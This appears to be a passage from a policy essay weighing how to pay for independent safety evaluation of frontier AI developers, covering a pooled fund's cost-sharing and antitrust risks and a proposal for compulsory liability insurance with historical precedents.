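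The four developers would struggle to agree on a formula by themselves. If they voted, C and D would choose revenue and B wouldn't care, so A would lose the vote and pay half the total. A might then refuse to join. Averaging the two rules looks like a plausible compromise, and would charge A $40 million, B $30 million, C $17.5 million and D $12.5 million. The PCAOB's measure, market value, would work badly here because Google's market value also reflects its advertising business.

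With so few contributors, each developer could use its bill to work out confidential information about its rivals' spending. Developer C, billed $20 million of a $100 million fund for its $10 billion of computing, could calculate that its three rivals spend $40 billion between them. The fund could limit this by using older figures or sorting developers into broad bands.

### Free riders and large contributors

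A developer that paid nothing into a voluntary fund would still benefit from any shared tests and from the public trust that the evaluations created. Clubs usually deal with free riders by refusing to serve them, but refusing to evaluate a developer is a weak threat if it doesn't want outsiders examining its models.

One departure could also lead to others. If A left the revenue-based fund, the other three would have to double their payments to keep it at $100 million, and D might question why it should pay more while the largest company paid nothing.

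A legislature could adapt the PCAOB's solution by barring a developer from releasing a new frontier model while its contribution was overdue. Under the earlier assumptions, a six-week delay could cost a company of Anthropic's size about $530 million in sales, so even A would pay its $50 million.

Large contributors might also expect a say in how the fund works. Developer A would provide half of the revenue-based fund, a far larger share than Washington Mutual provided of its regulator's funding. If contributions were compulsory, A could not threaten to leave. The fund would also need a budget fixed for several years and a rule that contributors get no votes.

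Even then, all four developers might want lenient evaluators. A pool stops an evaluator from depending on one client's goodwill, but if developers control the fund, the evaluator still depends on the goodwill of the industry. The central pool in the Gujarat trial avoided this problem because the plants had no control over it. Developers could reasonably advise an AI fund on testing methods and security, but they shouldn't help pick the evaluators.

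A single fund would also have a lot of power over evaluators. An evaluator that fell out with the fund's manager might have no other customer, and one with an unusual method might never get it onto the approved list. It would therefore help if donors kept supporting some evaluators outside the fund, as they now support METR.

### Would a fund break antitrust law?

A voluntary fund would be an agreement between competitors, and American antitrust law restricts such agreements. A recent lawsuit shows how quickly someone might object. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, on behalf of subscribers across the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that the alleged agreement was made largely in public on 12 September. Amodei published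 an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies expressed support within hours. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but not that rivals may agree to do it together (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They also say they don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

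The case is still at an early stage. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but the ruling doesn't decide whether anyone broke the law.

A fund that only paid for evaluations should be easier to defend legally than an agreement to slow development, because it wouldn't stop any developer from releasing better models. The legal risk would grow if members also agreed to hold back each model until the fund's evaluators had finished testing it. If members jointly set the evaluators' pay, the evaluators could bring a separate complaint. Discussions about testing could also reveal what rivals were about to release.

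Koivula and Tlaie expect a nonprofit manager to ease antitrust concerns. It could keep each developer's confidential information away from the others, but hiring a nonprofit to carry out an illegal agreement between competitors doesn't make the agreement legal.

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some of them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption. A law that set contributions to a fund would carry less antitrust risk than a waiver, because developers would be obeying the law rather than negotiating a formula among themselves.

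A victory for the companies might not do much to clarify whether a voluntary fund would be legal, because the court could decide that a few supportive public statements don't amount to an agreement, whereas the members of a fund would have to sign one.

### Weil's plan for compulsory insurance

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that insurers evaluate AI developers. Weil argues that an independent verification organisation loses too little when it passes an unsafe developer, whereas an insurer has to pay for the resulting harm.

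Under this plan, the law would require frontier developers to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Before agreeing a price, the insurer would assess how much computing power a developer's models used, what they could do and who would use them. It could use its own specialists for this or hire an independent evaluator. The policy would typically last a year, during which the insurer would keep monitoring the developer and could refuse further cover unless the developer fixed a fault. A new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. If the developer was legally liable for harm, the insurer would pay, up to the policy's limit.

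The developer would therefore pay for the evaluation through its premium and for any retrofit directly. The government would have to check that insurers could pay their claims, but insurers would make most of the judgements about AI. Weil thinks Congress could add the requirement to the FRONTIER Act.

The developer would still choose its insurer, so it could still look for a lenient one, but leniency would cost the insurer money. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full loss at 1% when it is really 2%. It would undercharge by $10 million a year, roughly what a team of six embedded evaluators costs, so paying for a thorough evaluation could make sense. On a $100 million policy, the same mistake would cost $1 million a year, and the insurer would probably settle for a much cheaper evaluation. The minimum coverage required by law would therefore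 largely determine how closely insurers examined developers.

It would also affect which retrofits developers made. Halving a 2% risk on the $1 billion policy would save about $10 million a year in premiums. That would easily pay for correcting some settings, but not for monitoring that added $48 million a year to a developer's costs. The insurer could require the monitoring anyway, but a competing insurer might offer cover without it.

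Liability insurance pays only when the developer is legally responsible. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital, the insurer might owe nothing unless the hospital proved that the developer had been careless. Once it had sold the policy, the insurer would also share the developer's interest in defeating the claim, and might prefer to keep a damaging finding quiet. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would hold them liable for false ones. I think the plan depends heavily on that requirement.

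Weil contrasts compulsory insurance with laws that protect certified developers from lawsuits, using an early version of California's SB 813 as his main example. He wrote that the bill had failed, but Newsom signed a changed version six weeks later. Under that version, an audit can help a developer in court but doesn't shield it. A Connecticut law from this spring sets up a similar arrangement and lets the state approve up to five verification organisations. Weil's wider criticism still applies in California, because developers there choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

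### Do the precedents support it?

Weil's first precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies electrical goods. By his account, fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay UL, and Weil thinks it still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they look for a certificate they can trust. AI models differ in that they can harm people who never chose to use them, though a faulty heater can also burn down a neighbour's flat. If UL has stayed reliable for decades since manufacturers began paying, as Weil accepts, insurers' money can't be the only thing that keeps a certifier honest.

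The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars, is a closer match. American car insurers fund it because they pay for the harm their customers' cars do to others. It is also a pooled fund, since many insurers share the cost of tests that all of them can use. AI insurers could set up something similar, so that developers wouldn't have to admit a separate team from each insurer. But an AI institute would have few accidents against which to check its ratings, whereas car insurers can use their huge numbers of claims to check whether highly rated cars do less damage.

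Nuclear insurance supports Weil's plan less than he suggests. He points out that under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, insurers formed pools to cover reactors before any had melted down. This shows that insurers will accept a new kind of risk, but they offered only $60 million of cover for each plant. Congress added up to $500 million of government money and capped total liability at $560 million, so private insurers covered only about 11% of the maximum payout.

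Koivula and Tlaie describe a similar, older case. After a steam boiler killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German inspection bodies that now test cars and many other products. Because the owners paid for inspections and accidents from the same pool, they had a reason to want honest inspectors.

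### Pricing without loss records

Insurers usually base prices on past losses, and frontier AI has had few large ones. Weil argues that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to sell cover. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses, and sold cyber insurance while still collecting data. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London cover losses from chatbots' mistakes. Insurers charge more when they have little evidence about a risk, which rewards developers that make their systems easier to examine.

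This works well for moderate harms. But a satellite insurer knows the most it can lose on a launch, and soon finds out whether it failed. A single flaw in a popular AI model could stay hidden for a year and then harm thousands of businesses on the same day. Koivula and Tlaie, who also want insurers to reward developers for credible evaluations, warn that AI risks are more systemic and global than those of the car industry.

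An insurer that couldn't tell whether the yearly chance of paying out a $1 billion policy was 0.5% or 5% might charge at least $50 million to be safe. Anthropic could afford that, at about 0.1% of its yearly revenue, but a start-up probably couldn't. If a developer slowed down because it couldn't afford insurance, Weil would see that as the system working. That view is fair if the price reflects real danger, but less so if it mainly reflects the insurer's ignorance. If no insurer offered enough cover, the rule would amount to a ban, and legislators would be under pressure to postpone it, as the EU did with its medical device rules when it ran short of assessors.

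### Catastrophes larger than any insurer's capital

If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion of capital can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would have little reason to spend more than $10 million a year on preventing the disaster, even though prevention would be worth up to $1 billion a year to society.

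Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and says no private pool of capital could cover such a loss. He admits that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor for extreme risks. His plan is therefore meant for harms that insurers can pay for, with other measures for the rest.

One proposal would make every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused. American nuclear operators already have a similar duty after an accident at someone else's reactor. The rule would give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety and make more money available for victims. But a handful of developers would provide a much smaller pool, relative to each contributor's size, than 95 reactors do, and the developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt.

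The government could also share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism insurance. That programme caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, less than 1% of Weil's figure for COVID-19. Congress could set a higher limit for AI, but taxpayers would then carry more of the risk. If the government's share replaced part of the insurer's, the insurer would also have less reason to check the developer carefully.

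A third suggestion is that courts award punitive damages after a near miss, based on how bad the catastrophe could have been. A developer would then pay for some of the danger before a catastrophe happened. But courts would have to estimate how close the disaster had come. Some American states also don't let insurance cover punitive damages, so the threat of them would motivate developers there but not their insurers.

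Weil's most practical reply is that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and catastrophic harm. Weakened safeguards and poor containment made July's attack on Hugging Face possible, and similar failures could cause far worse harm. An insurer that demanded better containment to avoid paying for another such attack would also make a catastrophe less likely.

This seems right for containment and protecting model weights, but much less so for biological weapons. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen would prevent very few everyday insurance claims, so an insurer would gain little from testing it. Weil wants the government to keep watching the risks that premiums don't reflect, and taxpayers or a pooled fund would have to pay for that work.
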